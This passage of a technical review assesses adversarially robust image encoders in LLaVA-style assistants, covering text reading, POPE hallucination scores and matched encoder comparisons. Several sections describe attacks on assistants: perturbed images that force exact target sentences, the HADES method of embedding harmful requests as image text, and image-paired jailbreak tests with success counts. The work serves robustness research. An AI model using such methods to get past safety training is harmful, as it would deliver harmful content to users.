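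FARE's label-free loss does not reward an encoder for ignoring text, but FARE was fine-tuned on ImageNet, which was not designed to teach reading. Repeating the fine-tuning on photographs full of signs and packaging would show how much of the 28% drop comes from the choice of images, and would take no more compute than the original run.

Web-scale pretraining has not entirely removed the loss in reading accuracy. AdvXLCLIP-L, which matches the standard encoder in size, scores four points lower (a 9% relative drop) on 500 questions, though part of that gap could be chance. Adversarial instruction tuning at 8/255 lowered the ΔCLIP assistant's clean TextVQA accuracy from 42.7% to 38.2% and raised its accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 17.7% to 22.5%. Tuning at 4/255 did not lower clean accuracy in the same test.

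### Attack images that contain readable text

An encoder that reads text well can give an attacker another way to manipulate the assistant. When Wang and colleagues tried to force exact sentences from the two Δ²LLaVA assistants at 16/255, parts of the target sentence seemed to appear faintly in some of the attack images, even though the attack only adjusted colour values to make that sentence more probable.

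A plausible explanation is that robust training forces the attack to change something the encoder still responds to. Against standard CLIP, a pattern that looks like noise is enough to produce any sentence. Once training has made such patterns ineffective, the most direct way to produce a specific sentence is to write it in the image. A budget of 16/255 lets each pixel value change by up to 16 steps, so a letter and its background can differ by up to 32, which is enough for faint writing.

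The observation is based on sample images, and Wang and colleagues did not count how often the letters appeared. They suggest training assistants on images that contain misleading text, but leave that for future work.

An attacker can also use visible text. HADES, an attack on an assistant's safety training, puts the harmful part of a request into the picture as text and adds a generated image on the same theme. When Malik and colleagues tested it in 2025 with 600 harmful instructions, it succeeded in 62% of cases with the standard CLIP, 56% with FARE⁴, 48% with AdvXL-G and 45% with AdvXL-H.

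The encoders that resisted HADES best in the study also read text worst. The four encoders scored 44.1%, 33.4%, 24.3% and 25.1% on TextVQA. The study presents the lower HADES success rates as a benefit of robust encoders, but an assistant cannot act on a harmful instruction that it cannot read, so part of the apparent protection may be lost reading ability. Repeating the test with AdvXLCLIP-H, which reads about as well as CLIP, would show how much.

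### Documents, charts and dense text

There appears to be no published test of an adversarially trained encoder on scanned documents, charts or pages of dense text. TextVQA is a poor substitute, because its answers are usually a few words printed on an object. LLaVA-1.5 would also be a poor assistant for such a test, because even its standard encoder could hardly read a full page. When a page with 60 lines is scaled to 336 pixels high, each line gets fewer than six pixels, less than half the height of a patch.

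The closest evidence comes from *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026), which tested 18 models under ordinary image damage on 812 examples, from receipts and handwriting to charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Charts and tables were substantially more fragile than document-like images, and models with higher clean accuracy were not necessarily more robust. An assistant can read a number in a chart correctly and still misread the chart by attaching the number to the wrong bar. If robust encoders are also less precise about where text is, they could lose more accuracy on charts than on TextVQA, but this is a guess.

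*Counterfeit Answers* (2025), which studies attacks on models that answer questions directly from page images, uses a measure that gives partial credit for nearly correct strings. A model that reads "17:40" as "17:46" gets one of five characters wrong and scores 0.8, while TextVQA's rule would give it 0. Scoring robust encoders this way would show whether they misread single characters or miss the text altogether.

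## Whether robust encoders make an assistant hallucinate more

Object hallucination means that an answer or caption mentions something the picture does not contain. In three studies, LLaVA-1.5 scored lower on the standard hallucination test with every robust encoder than with the original CLIP. The score, out of 100, fell by eight or nine points with FARE⁴ and by one to three with encoders trained on attacked web images from the start. The test also penalizes overlooking things that are there, which probably explains some of the drop.

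### The POPE test

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, proposed a test called POPE, short for polling-based object probing evaluation. It asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" and accepts only yes or no. Half of the questions concern objects in the picture and half concern absent ones. The version that *Nullu* (2024) describes uses 500 COCO photographs with six questions each, which makes 3,000 questions for each of three sets. The sets differ in how they choose the absent objects. For a photograph of a kitchen with an oven and a sink, they might work as follows:

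- The random set picks any absent object, perhaps a surfboard.
- The popular set picks absent objects that are common in the whole dataset, perhaps a car.
- The adversarial set picks absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture, perhaps a refrigerator.

The adversarial set uses ordinary photographs, with no adversarial perturbations. It is difficult because the absent objects would fit the scene.

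Studies of robust encoders report POPE results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of present objects that get a "yes". With TP for correct yeses, FP for wrong yeses and FN for wrong noes,

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

The table shows four invented assistants answering 1,500 questions about present objects and 1,500 about absent ones.

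| Assistant | Yes to present objects | Yes to absent objects | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1,260 | 180 | 86.0% | 85.7 |
| Overlooks more | 1,050 | 180 | 79.0% | 76.9 |
| Invents more | 1,260 | 520 | 74.7% | 76.8 |
| Always answers yes | 1,500 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 66.7 |

The second assistant hallucinates no more objects than the first, and the third hallucinates almost three times as many, yet their F1 scores are nearly the same. An assistant that answers yes to every question, whatever the image shows, scores 66.7, so a score in the low 70s is poor.

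### Scores with robust encoders

The table gives F1 averaged over the three sets, for LLaVA-1.5 7B on clean images.

| Encoder | Schlarmann and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 84.5 | 85.9 | 86.4 |
| FARE² | 80.8 | | |
| FARE⁴ | 76.3 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| TeCoA² | 75.9 | | |
| TeCoA⁴ | 72.2 | 75.0 | |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | | | 74.3 |
| ΔCLIP | | 84.8 | |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | | | 83.4 |

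The three studies found similar gaps for FARE⁴, which scores 8.2, 8.1 and 9.3 points below CLIP. Wang and colleagues suggest that the published TeCoA and FARE encoders make some mistakes, such as missing two traffic lights, because they take smaller input images. Image size can't be the main cause of FARE⁴'s gap, because Malik and colleagues retrained it at 336 pixels and found the largest gap of the three.

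The size of the attacks used in training matters more. FARE² loses 3.7 points, less than half as much as FARE⁴. ΔCLIP and AdvXLCLIP-L, which were trained on attacked web images, lose the least, at 1.1 and 2.9 points. ΔCLIP's loss could be partly chance, since a score near 85 on 3,000 questions has a margin of error of at least half a point. ΔCLIP is also larger than the CLIP encoder.

Schlarmann and colleagues list a lower hallucination rate among FARE's advantages, and Wang and colleagues announce "fewer hallucinations" in their abstract, but both are comparing with earlier robust encoders. FARE hallucinates less than TeCoA, and ΔCLIP less than either. The original CLIP still has the best average in all three studies.

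Malik and colleagues' last training step, adversarial instruction tuning, raised the score from 83.4 to 84.8, still below CLIP's 86.4. Their conclusion that robust training "improves semantic grounding rather than degrading it" describes only that step. Wang and colleagues claim "no significant hallucination uptick" for their models, which is fair for ΔCLIP but less so for their most heavily tuned assistant, which scored 83.0.

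### Overlooked objects and invented ones

The published averages don't separate overlooked objects from invented ones, but comparing scores on the three question sets can help tell them apart. The sets differ only in which absent objects they ask about, so overlooking objects that are present should lower all three scores by similar amounts. Inventing objects that fit the scene should lower the adversarial score most. The table shows how many points each assistant scores below the one that uses the original CLIP in the same study.

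| Encoder and tuning | Study | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE⁴ | Schlarmann and colleagues | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| TeCoA⁴ | Schlarmann and colleagues | 12.6 | 12.1 | 12.4 |
| FARE⁴ | Malik and colleagues | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | Malik and colleagues | 12.1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Malik and colleagues | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, tuned at 4/255 | Malik and colleagues | 0.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
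| ΔCLIP | Wang and colleagues | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| ΔCLIP, tuned at 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| ΔCLIP, tuned at 8/255 | Wang and colleagues | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.2 |

The table omits the FARE⁴ scores from Wang and colleagues, which are 75.5 on the random set and 79.9 on the adversarial set. These two scores were probably swapped, since every other assistant in the three studies scores highest on the random set and lowest on the adversarial set. A swap would not affect the average.

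The fine-tuned encoders lose almost the same amount on all three sets, which suggests that much of their loss comes from overlooked objects. An assistant that invented objects regardless of the scene would show the same pattern, but that explanation seems less likely.

The sample answers that Schlarmann and colleagues show are consistent with this. LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ twice denied the presence of an object that was in the picture, once when many people were clearly visible. It answered correctly with the other two encoders. But it reported a nonexistent knife with all three encoders, including the original CLIP.

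The fine-tuned encoders also cause the assistant to invent some objects. Wang and colleagues show an image of a girl riding a kick scooter, possibly in a park. With TeCoA and FARE, LLaVA wrongly confirmed that there was a bench, apparently because benches are common in such places. The FARE⁴ caption described earlier, which called a boat a sled with a dog in it, is another case. Publishing precision and recall beside F1 would show how common each kind of error is, and would require no new experiments.

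### Adversarial instruction tuning

Studies disagree about whether adversarial instruction tuning, which trains the assistant on attacked images while it learns to follow requests, reduces hallucination. Malik and colleagues found that it raised the average F1 from 83.4 to 84.8, or to 83.8 when they also attacked the images in the first training stage. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered the score from 84.8 to 84.2 when they tuned at 4/255 and to 83.0 at 8/255.

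The studies used different encoders, and only Malik and colleagues kept theirs frozen during tuning. These differences could have affected the results. The drop of 0.6 points at 4/255 could also be chance.

The improvement is the more surprising result, because the same tuning lowered the assistant's clean scores on captions and questions. Tuning may have raised the score by making the assistant more willing to answer yes. Suppose an assistant confirms 1,140 of 1,500 present objects and 90 of 1,500 absent ones, which gives an F1 of 83.5 and an accuracy of 85.0%. If it then answers yes more readily and confirms 1,230 present and 195 absent objects, its F1 rises to 84.1, even though its accuracy falls to 84.5% and it hallucinates more than twice as many objects.

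The scores on the three sets are consistent with this. After tuning, Malik and colleagues' assistant nearly matched CLIP on the random set but was still 3.2 points behind on the adversarial set. The tuned ΔCLIP assistants also fell furthest behind on the adversarial set. So in both studies, the tuned assistants were still relatively weak at rejecting absent objects that would fit the scene.

Training on attacked pictures may teach the language model to rely more on what such scenes usually contain, because the visual evidence in attacked pictures is less reliable. This is a guess, and a simple way to check it would be to compare how often each assistant answers yes.

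### How much the encoder contributes

Schlarmann and colleagues changed only the encoder, which isolates its influence fairly well. F1 fell by between 3.7 points with FARE² and 12.3 with TeCoA⁴, though some of the drop may come from keeping the old projector.

Hallucination also depends on the rest of the assistant, since Malik and colleagues gained 1.4 points by changing only the projector and the language model. In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA scored 3.3 points lower on the adversarial set than on the random one even with the original CLIP, so some errors come from learned associations about which objects belong in a scene. Those associations could be in the language model or in CLIP, which learned from captions that mention the same objects together.

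### Attributes, counts and free captions

POPE tests only whether an object is present, not its colour, position or relation to other objects, and its questions cover only the objects that COCO labels. If LLaVA describes two horses as one, as it did with FARE⁴, it can still get full marks for confirming that there is a horse. POPE doesn't have the assistant describe images, so it can't measure what the assistant would invent unprompted.

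Other tests cover some of these gaps:

- *H-POPE* (2024) follows each question about a present object with questions about its attributes. Its hardest version borrows the attribute from something else in the same picture. If a photograph shows a red bus and a white car, it might ask whether the car is red. An encoder that preserved both objects but blurred which colour belonged to which would pass POPE and fail this test.
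- MME-Hall, which *Generate, but Verify* (2025) uses, covers existence, counting, position and colour. It is a part of MME, but the MME scores published for robust encoders also include other categories, so they don't show how much of the loss is hallucination.
- CHAIR, an older measure, checks free captions for objects that are not in the picture. It counts only inventions, so overlooked objects do not lower the score. But it favours vague captions, because "a person holding a blue object" names almost nothing that could be wrong.
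- *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) adds a test on photographs from Pascal VOC, a dataset with 20 kinds of object. It asks about one present object and three absent ones per picture, 9,000 questions in all. An assistant that always answered yes would score an F1 of 40 there, compared with 66.7 on POPE, so the test penalizes invention more heavily.

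The most informative addition would be to test the published robust encoders on both H-POPE and CHAIR, because an encoder could get a better CHAIR score by picking up less of the image.

### When poor sight passes for safety

Tests of targeted attacks have a similar weakness. Schlarmann and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the assistant's output contains the attacker's exact sentence. Wang and colleagues use the same definition, with people judging the outputs. Under this definition, a caption unrelated to the picture counts as a successful defence, so an assistant that described every picture as "a photo" would get a perfect score.

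Wang and colleagues point out this bias and therefore report the CIDEr score of the assistant's captions along with the attack success rate. The table gives both measures at three attack budgets.

| Assistant | CIDEr, 4/255 | Success, 4/255 | CIDEr, 8/255 | Success, 8/255 | CIDEr, 16/255 | Success, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, CLIP | 0.7 | 100% | 0.7 | 100% | 0.7 | 100% |
| LLaVA, TeCoA⁴ | 65.2 | 0% | 54.5 | 0% | 21.9 | 26.7% |
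| LLaVA, FARE⁴ | 80.4 | 0% | 57.9 | 1.7% | 8.0 | 65.0% |
| ΔLLaVA | 121.1 | 0% | 103.5 | 1.7% | 18.3 | 55.0% |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 113.3 | 0% | 91.3 | 0% | 41.2 | 20.0% |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 107.8 | 0% | 94.5 | 0% | 37.0 | 3.3% |

At 4/255, only the caption scores distinguish the five robust assistants. At 16/255, the attack succeeds about half as often against TeCoA⁴ as against ΔLLaVA. Wang and colleagues exaggerate when they suggest that TeCoA⁴ gains this resistance by producing output "without regard to the visual input". In their own tests, LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ scores 94.0 on clean COCO images, which would be impossible without using the picture. It is plausible, though, that an encoder that passes on less of the picture also gives an attacker less influence over the output.

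Successful attacks pull down the caption scores at 16/255, because each one produces a caption that scores almost zero. If we count those captions as zero, the captions from failed attacks average about 30 with TeCoA⁴, 41 with ΔLLaVA, 52 with Δ²LLaVA⁴ and 38 with Δ²LLaVA⁸. Even Δ²LLaVA⁸, which almost never produces the attacker's sentence, describes images far worse at 16/255 than at 4/255.

An attack can also fail because it is too weak. Wang and colleagues ran theirs for 5,000 iterations and succeeded against FARE⁴ in 1.7% of cases at 8/255. Malik and colleagues ran theirs for 10,000 iterations and report that attacks at 8/255 largely succeeded against robust CLIP encoders such as FARE⁴, though they used the version of FARE⁴ retrained at 336 pixels. When Schlarmann and colleagues cut the number of iterations from 10,000 to 500, their success rate against the original CLIP at 2/255 fell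 from 100% to 59.3%.

Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA's resistance to jailbreaks with 40 harmful text requests, each paired with a picture altered to make the assistant comply. The table shows how many requests succeeded.

| Encoder | Unaltered picture | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE⁴ | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

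At attack strengths up to 32/255, the robust encoders keep the number of harmful answers close to what it was without an attack. An encoder that passed on nothing from the picture would do the same, because the harmful request is in the text. TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ protect the assistant about equally well, although LLaVA describes pictures much better with FARE⁴, so this test evidently does not measure how well the assistant sees. Schlarmann and colleagues call the results preliminary and warn that they might overestimate robustness. At 64/255 the number of harmful answers rises to 23 with both encoders, so both still pass on enough of the picture for a strong attack to work.

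## Whether the gap closes in like-for-like comparisons

The claim that robust pretraining sacrifices almost no performance rests mainly on ΔCLIP, which Wang and colleagues compared with OpenAI's CLIP. ΔCLIP is also the larger model, a ViT-H with about 632 million parameters, while the CLIP encoder is a ViT-L with 304 million. ΔCLIP was trained on DataComp-1B, which is newer and larger than the collection OpenAI used. On clean ImageNet images, ΔCLIP scores 1.8 points lower than CLIP and 7.0 points lower than a standard encoder of its own size trained on the same image collection.

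### A standard ViT-H trained on the same images

Zeyu Wang and Cihang Xie, who both worked on ΔCLIP, had already trained such an encoder with Xianhang Li. *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023) describes this encoder, CLIPA-H/14. Like ΔCLIP, it takes 336-pixel images. It was trained in three stages of increasing image size, a schedule that ΔCLIP later followed. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on clean images in percent.

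| Dataset | CLIP, ViT-L | CLIPA, ViT-H | ΔCLIP, ViT-H | ΔCLIP behind CLIP | ΔCLIP behind CLIPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 81.8 | 74.8 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.9 | 75.6 | 66.7 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5 | 82.7 | 46.1 | 31.4 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.1 | 94.4 | 91.3 | −2.2 | 3.1 |
| ObjectNet | 71.7 | 77.4 | 63.3 | 8.4 | 14.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.0 | 72.8 | 68.3 | −7.3 | 4.5 |
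| Average | 74.5 | 80.8 | 68.4 | 6.1 | 12.4 |

The average gap doubles, and ΔCLIP now trails on all six datasets, including the two where it had beaten CLIP.

CLIPA-H/14 was trained on the same image collection as ΔCLIP and did better than CLIP on ImageNet-A. The earlier explanation, that CLIP leads ΔCLIP there because of OpenAI's private training data, therefore can't be right, and robust training is the most likely cause. Without ImageNet-A, which dominates the averages, the contrast is sharper, with ΔCLIP trailing CLIP by 1.0 point and CLIPA by 7.5.

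CLIPA-H/14 is not a perfect match for ΔCLIP, because it trained on about 13.4 billion samples and ΔCLIP on 5.8 billion. Two other CLIPA-H/14 models give a rough estimate of the effect of this difference. One reached 72.8% on ImageNet, and the other, trained on about five times as many samples from a larger dataset, reached 77.9%. If the whole gain came from the number of samples, ΔCLIP's shorter training would explain two or three points of its seven-point gap. The remaining four or five points would be the ImageNet accuracy lost to robustness.

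Scores for a CLIPA-H/14 trained on a different web collection, LAION-2B, are available for seven of the other datasets on which Wang and colleagues tested ΔCLIP. This CLIPA model averages 82.7% on the seven datasets, compared with 75.0% for ΔCLIP. ΔCLIP trailed OpenAI's CLIP by only 2.3 points on the same datasets. The largest differences between CLIPA and ΔCLIP are on EuroSAT's satellite images (26 points) and on textures (11 points), and ΔCLIP had beaten OpenAI's CLIP on textures.

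### Retrieval and machine-written captions

Retrieval at first seems to support the claim of no cost. The table shows how often each encoder returns the right item first.

| Encoder | Training captions | COCO, find image | COCO, find caption | Flickr30k, find image | Flickr30k, find caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPA, ViT-H | web | 49.2 | 67.2 | 76.3 | 90.3 |
| ΔCLIP, ViT-H | web and machine-written | 49.2 | 68.4 | 75.5 | 90.7 |
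| Best CLIPS model | web and machine-written | 57.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 96.6 |

ΔCLIP does as well as CLIPA-H/14, but half of ΔCLIP's training captions were machine-written, and such captions improve retrieval a great deal. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained standard encoders of up to ViT-H size on the same recaptioned images in *CLIPS*, also with a captioning loss. Their best model scores six to eight points higher than ΔCLIP on every retrieval test.

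Robustness doesn't account for all of that lead, because the CLIPS recipe also uses the captions better. Liu and colleagues found that long synthetic captions work best when the text encoder receives one randomly chosen sentence at a time, and they had a decoder predict the full caption separately. A robust encoder trained this way might recover some of the difference.

### What size and data are worth inside an assistant

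Neither a gap in classification nor ΔCLIP's advantages over CLIP necessarily carry over to an assistant. The experiments in *OpenVision* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) make it possible to estimate how much of each does. They trained standard encoders of several sizes on the recaptioned DataComp-1B and put each one, frozen, into an assistant built with LLaVA-1.5's recipe and the language model Llama-3-8B.

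Encoder size mattered little. At 224 pixels, their ViT-L scored 62.9 on GQA and 1,487 on the perception part of MME, while their ViT-H, with twice the parameters, scored 61.9 and 1,501. The two scored within 0.2 points of each other on SEED, a general benchmark. ΔCLIP's size is therefore probably a smaller advantage in LLaVA than in classification.

Training data mattered more. The table's second column shows the difference between ΔLLaVA, the assistant built on ΔCLIP, and LLaVA using the 336-pixel CLIP. The other columns show the same difference for assistants with standard ViT-L encoders trained on recaptioned images, one from OpenVision and one from its successor, *OpenVision 2* (2025).

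| Test | ΔLLaVA against CLIP | OpenVision against CLIP | OpenVision 2 against CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | −0.2 | +2.6 | +1.9 |
| ScienceQA | −1.6 | +2.0 | +4.4 |
| MME, perception (out of 2,000) | −70 | +50 | +11 |

If a standard encoder trained on ΔCLIP's data would have beaten CLIP by this much, the loss from robustness is the sum of the two differences, or two to three points on GQA, four to six on ScienceQA and 80 to 120 on MME. The OpenVision figures give a loss of about three points each on TextVQA and POPE. These estimates are rough because the OpenVision assistants use a different language model from ΔLLaVA. But a loss of a few points is more believable than the near-zero loss that the comparison with CLIP suggests, and it is well below the 7 to 12 points lost in classification.

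### Two ViT-L encoders in the same assistant

Malik and colleagues' June 2026 comparison of AdvXLCLIP-L with CLIP is the closest thing to a matched test inside an assistant, since both encoders are ViT-Ls. On clean images, the robust encoder averaged 96.1 on captions and 51.9% on questions, compared with 100.3 and 54.6% for CLIP. The table breaks down these averages but omits TextVQA, where the gap is about four points.

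| Encoder | COCO | Flickr30k | OKVQA | VQAv2 | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L | 121.3 | 79.4 | 56.3 | 75.5 | 43.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 71.9 | 53.8 | 72.4 | 42.3 |
| Gap | 1.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

The robust assistant's scores are about 4% lower than CLIP's on captions and 5% lower on questions. Nearly all of the caption loss is on Flickr30k, where caption scores also fell the most after every plug-in swap.

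The larger AdvXLCLIP-H narrows the gap. Its caption average is 100.0, 0.3 below CLIP's, and its gap on OKVQA is 1.4 points instead of 2.5. But this compares a robust ViT-H with a standard ViT-L. A like-for-like test would need an assistant built on a standard ViT-H, which Malik and colleagues did not report.

If a standard encoder gains little from doubling in size, as OpenVision's results suggest, an assistant with a standard ViT-H would score about as well as one with the standard ViT-L, and the robust ViT-H would nearly match the standard ViT-H. AdvXLCLIP gained 3.9 caption points from the same increase in size, so robust training may need a larger network. A developer who wants the same caption quality on clean images would then have to run an encoder twice as large on every image. This remains a guess, because OpenVision's tests don't include captioning.

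The main unmatched factor in this comparison is training data, and the mismatch may exaggerate how much robustness hurts the assistant. AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on DataComp-1B with its web captions. Li and colleagues also tested a standard ViT-L trained on DataComp-1B without machine-written captions. At 224 pixels it beat OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet, 79.2% to 75.5%, but the assistant did worse with it, scoring 57.8 against 60.8 on GQA and 1,382 against 1,443 on MME. AdvXLCLIP-L also trails CLIP by about three points on question answering, so a standard encoder trained on exactly the same data might not beat it.

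The mismatch in data probably makes the performance drop from robust training look smaller than it is for ΔCLIP and larger than it is for AdvXLCLIP-L. Confirming this would require training two encoders from the same recipe, one with adversarial attacks and one without, and building an assistant around each.

### How much chance and 500 images matter

Malik and colleagues scored 500 random images per dataset, which gives 2,000 questions across four question sets. An average near 50% would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. Comparing two assistants on the same questions is more precise than on separate samples, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap. If exactly one of the two were right on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the gap would be about one point, and the measured gap of 2.7 points would be unlikely to be chance.

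CLIP leads AdvXLCLIP-L on all six datasets. If the two encoders were equally good, CLIP would lead on all six only about once in 64 tries.

The comparison with the larger AdvXLCLIP-H is much less certain. That model scores 1.4 points above CLIP on COCO and 2.0 below it on Flickr30k, but 500 images per dataset are too few to confirm differences that small. Under the same assumption about disagreements, detecting a one-point gap in accuracy with reasonable confidence would take about 8,000 questions. Wang and colleagues used every available image for their clean scores, so sampling error is a smaller problem for those scores than the mismatch in size and data.

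### Input resolution and retraining

Higher resolution helps mostly with reading text in images. When Li and colleagues raised the input resolution of OpenAI's ViT-L from 224 to 336 pixels, scores rose by only 0.3 points on GQA and 1.5 on SEED, but by 3.0 on TextVQA. A robust encoder at 224 pixels is therefore at a modest disadvantage against a 336-pixel encoder on general questions, and at a larger one on questions about text.

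The effect of retraining the assistant is harder to judge. AdvXLCLIP-L and CLIP each have their own projector, so retraining doesn't affect that comparison. It does affect the comparison with FARE⁴, because Malik and colleagues treat FARE⁴ as a plug-in replacement. The old projector could account for some of the 8.5 points by which FARE⁴ trails AdvXLCLIP-L on clean captions.

### Attack strength and what the cost buys

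The strength of the attack does not affect clean scores, but it affects how much robustness a developer gets for the lost performance. The table gives average caption scores at 8/255 under a single APGD run and under the staged APGD-Ensemble.

| Encoder | Clean | Single run | Staged attack | Share of single-run score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | |
| FARE⁴ | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 33% |
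| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 37% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 65% |

FARE⁴ lowers the assistant's score on clean images by 12.8 points. It raises the score under attack by 33.9 points in the single run but by only 11.9 in the staged attack, which is less than the loss on clean images. AdvXLCLIP-L loses 4.2 points on clean images and gains 40.5 under the staged attack. The stronger attack therefore widens the advantage of pretraining, from 1.6 times FARE⁴'s score to 3.2 times. A study that used only the single run would rank the encoders in the same order but make the choice between them look much closer.

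Even two staged attacks can give different results. Wang and colleagues ran one on the published 224-pixel FARE⁴ at 8/255 and obtained an average caption score of 23.4, compared with 13.0 in the later study. The two studies differ in the number of pixels, the images and the details of the attack.

Malik and colleagues also found that their best assistant is about as robust to Carlini-Wagner attacks, which belong to a different family, as it is to APGD. This makes it less likely that its robustness is an artefact of one attack method, but the result doesn't show how the assistant would fare against attackers who use a larger budget.

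### From LLaVA-1.5 to newer assistants

Nearly all the evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, both from 2023. Wang and colleagues list other architectures as future work. Malik and colleagues repeated their test on a seven-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo, where their robust encoder beat both CLIP and FARE⁴ on every task. But they report average performance across clean and attacked images, so the result doesn't show how much the encoder reduced performance on clean images.

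Newer open assistants process images in more detail, and their developers often train the encoder together with the language model. Li and colleagues tested the effect of these changes by training assistants on the same encoders with a second recipe, Open-LLaVA-Next, which includes both. It resizes images to several larger shapes, such as 672 by 672 pixels, built from a base size of 336, and trains the encoder, projector and language model together on about a million examples.

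Changing the recipe changed how the encoders compared. At 336 pixels, OpenVision's ViT-L beat OpenAI's on all nine benchmarks in the LLaVA-1.5 set-up, but under Open-LLaVA-Next it won three, tied one and lost five. If a change of recipe can remove or reverse differences due to training data, it could do the same to differences due to robust training.

The direction may depend on the task. The table shows how far the standard DataComp-1B encoder trails OpenAI's under each recipe, at 224 pixels.

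| Benchmark | Gap in LLaVA-1.5 | Gap in Open-LLaVA-Next |
|---|---|---|
| GQA | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| SEED | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| ChartQA | 0.9 | 12.2 |

On general questions, joint training made up for most of the weaker encoder's deficit. On charts, LLaVA-1.5 showed no deficit only because it can barely read charts with any encoder, scoring 12 to 13. Open-LLaVA-Next scored 60.7 with OpenAI's encoder and 48.5 with the DataComp one. Robust encoders might follow the same pattern, losing less accuracy than the LLaVA-1.5 results suggest on everyday photographs and more on charts and documents. That would be a disadvantage, because developers now compare encoders largely on documents. In *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), for example, the encoder RICE-ViT beats Google's SigLIP 2 on 9 of 14 benchmarks, with leads of 3.5% to 4.9% on three tests of documents, infographics and charts.

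The encoder may lose its robustness in joint training. The assistant that Malik and colleagues tuned on attacked images became less robust when they let the encoder change as well. Developers usually train the encoder on clean images, which does nothing to keep it robust, so the loss of robustness would probably be larger. They would then have to choose between freezing the encoder, which gives up the gains of joint training, and attacking the images throughout training, which multiplies the compute needed.

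The larger images are less of an obstacle. At 672 by 672 pixels, an attacker controls about 1.35 million colour values, four times as many as at 336 by 336. But if the assistant encodes the picture in 336-pixel pieces, each piece is the size ΔCLIP was trained on. The robust encoder would also receive larger letters, which could reduce its losses in reading.

The standard encoders that robust ones are compared with have also improved. In the LLaVA-1.5 set-up of Li and colleagues, Google's first SigLIP encoder scored 63.3 on GQA at 384 pixels, against 61.1 for OpenAI's CLIP at 336. A robust encoder that equals CLIP is therefore about two points behind the newer standard encoder. Closing that gap would mean adversarially training the newer encoders in the same way, at the resolution and in the assistants that developers use.
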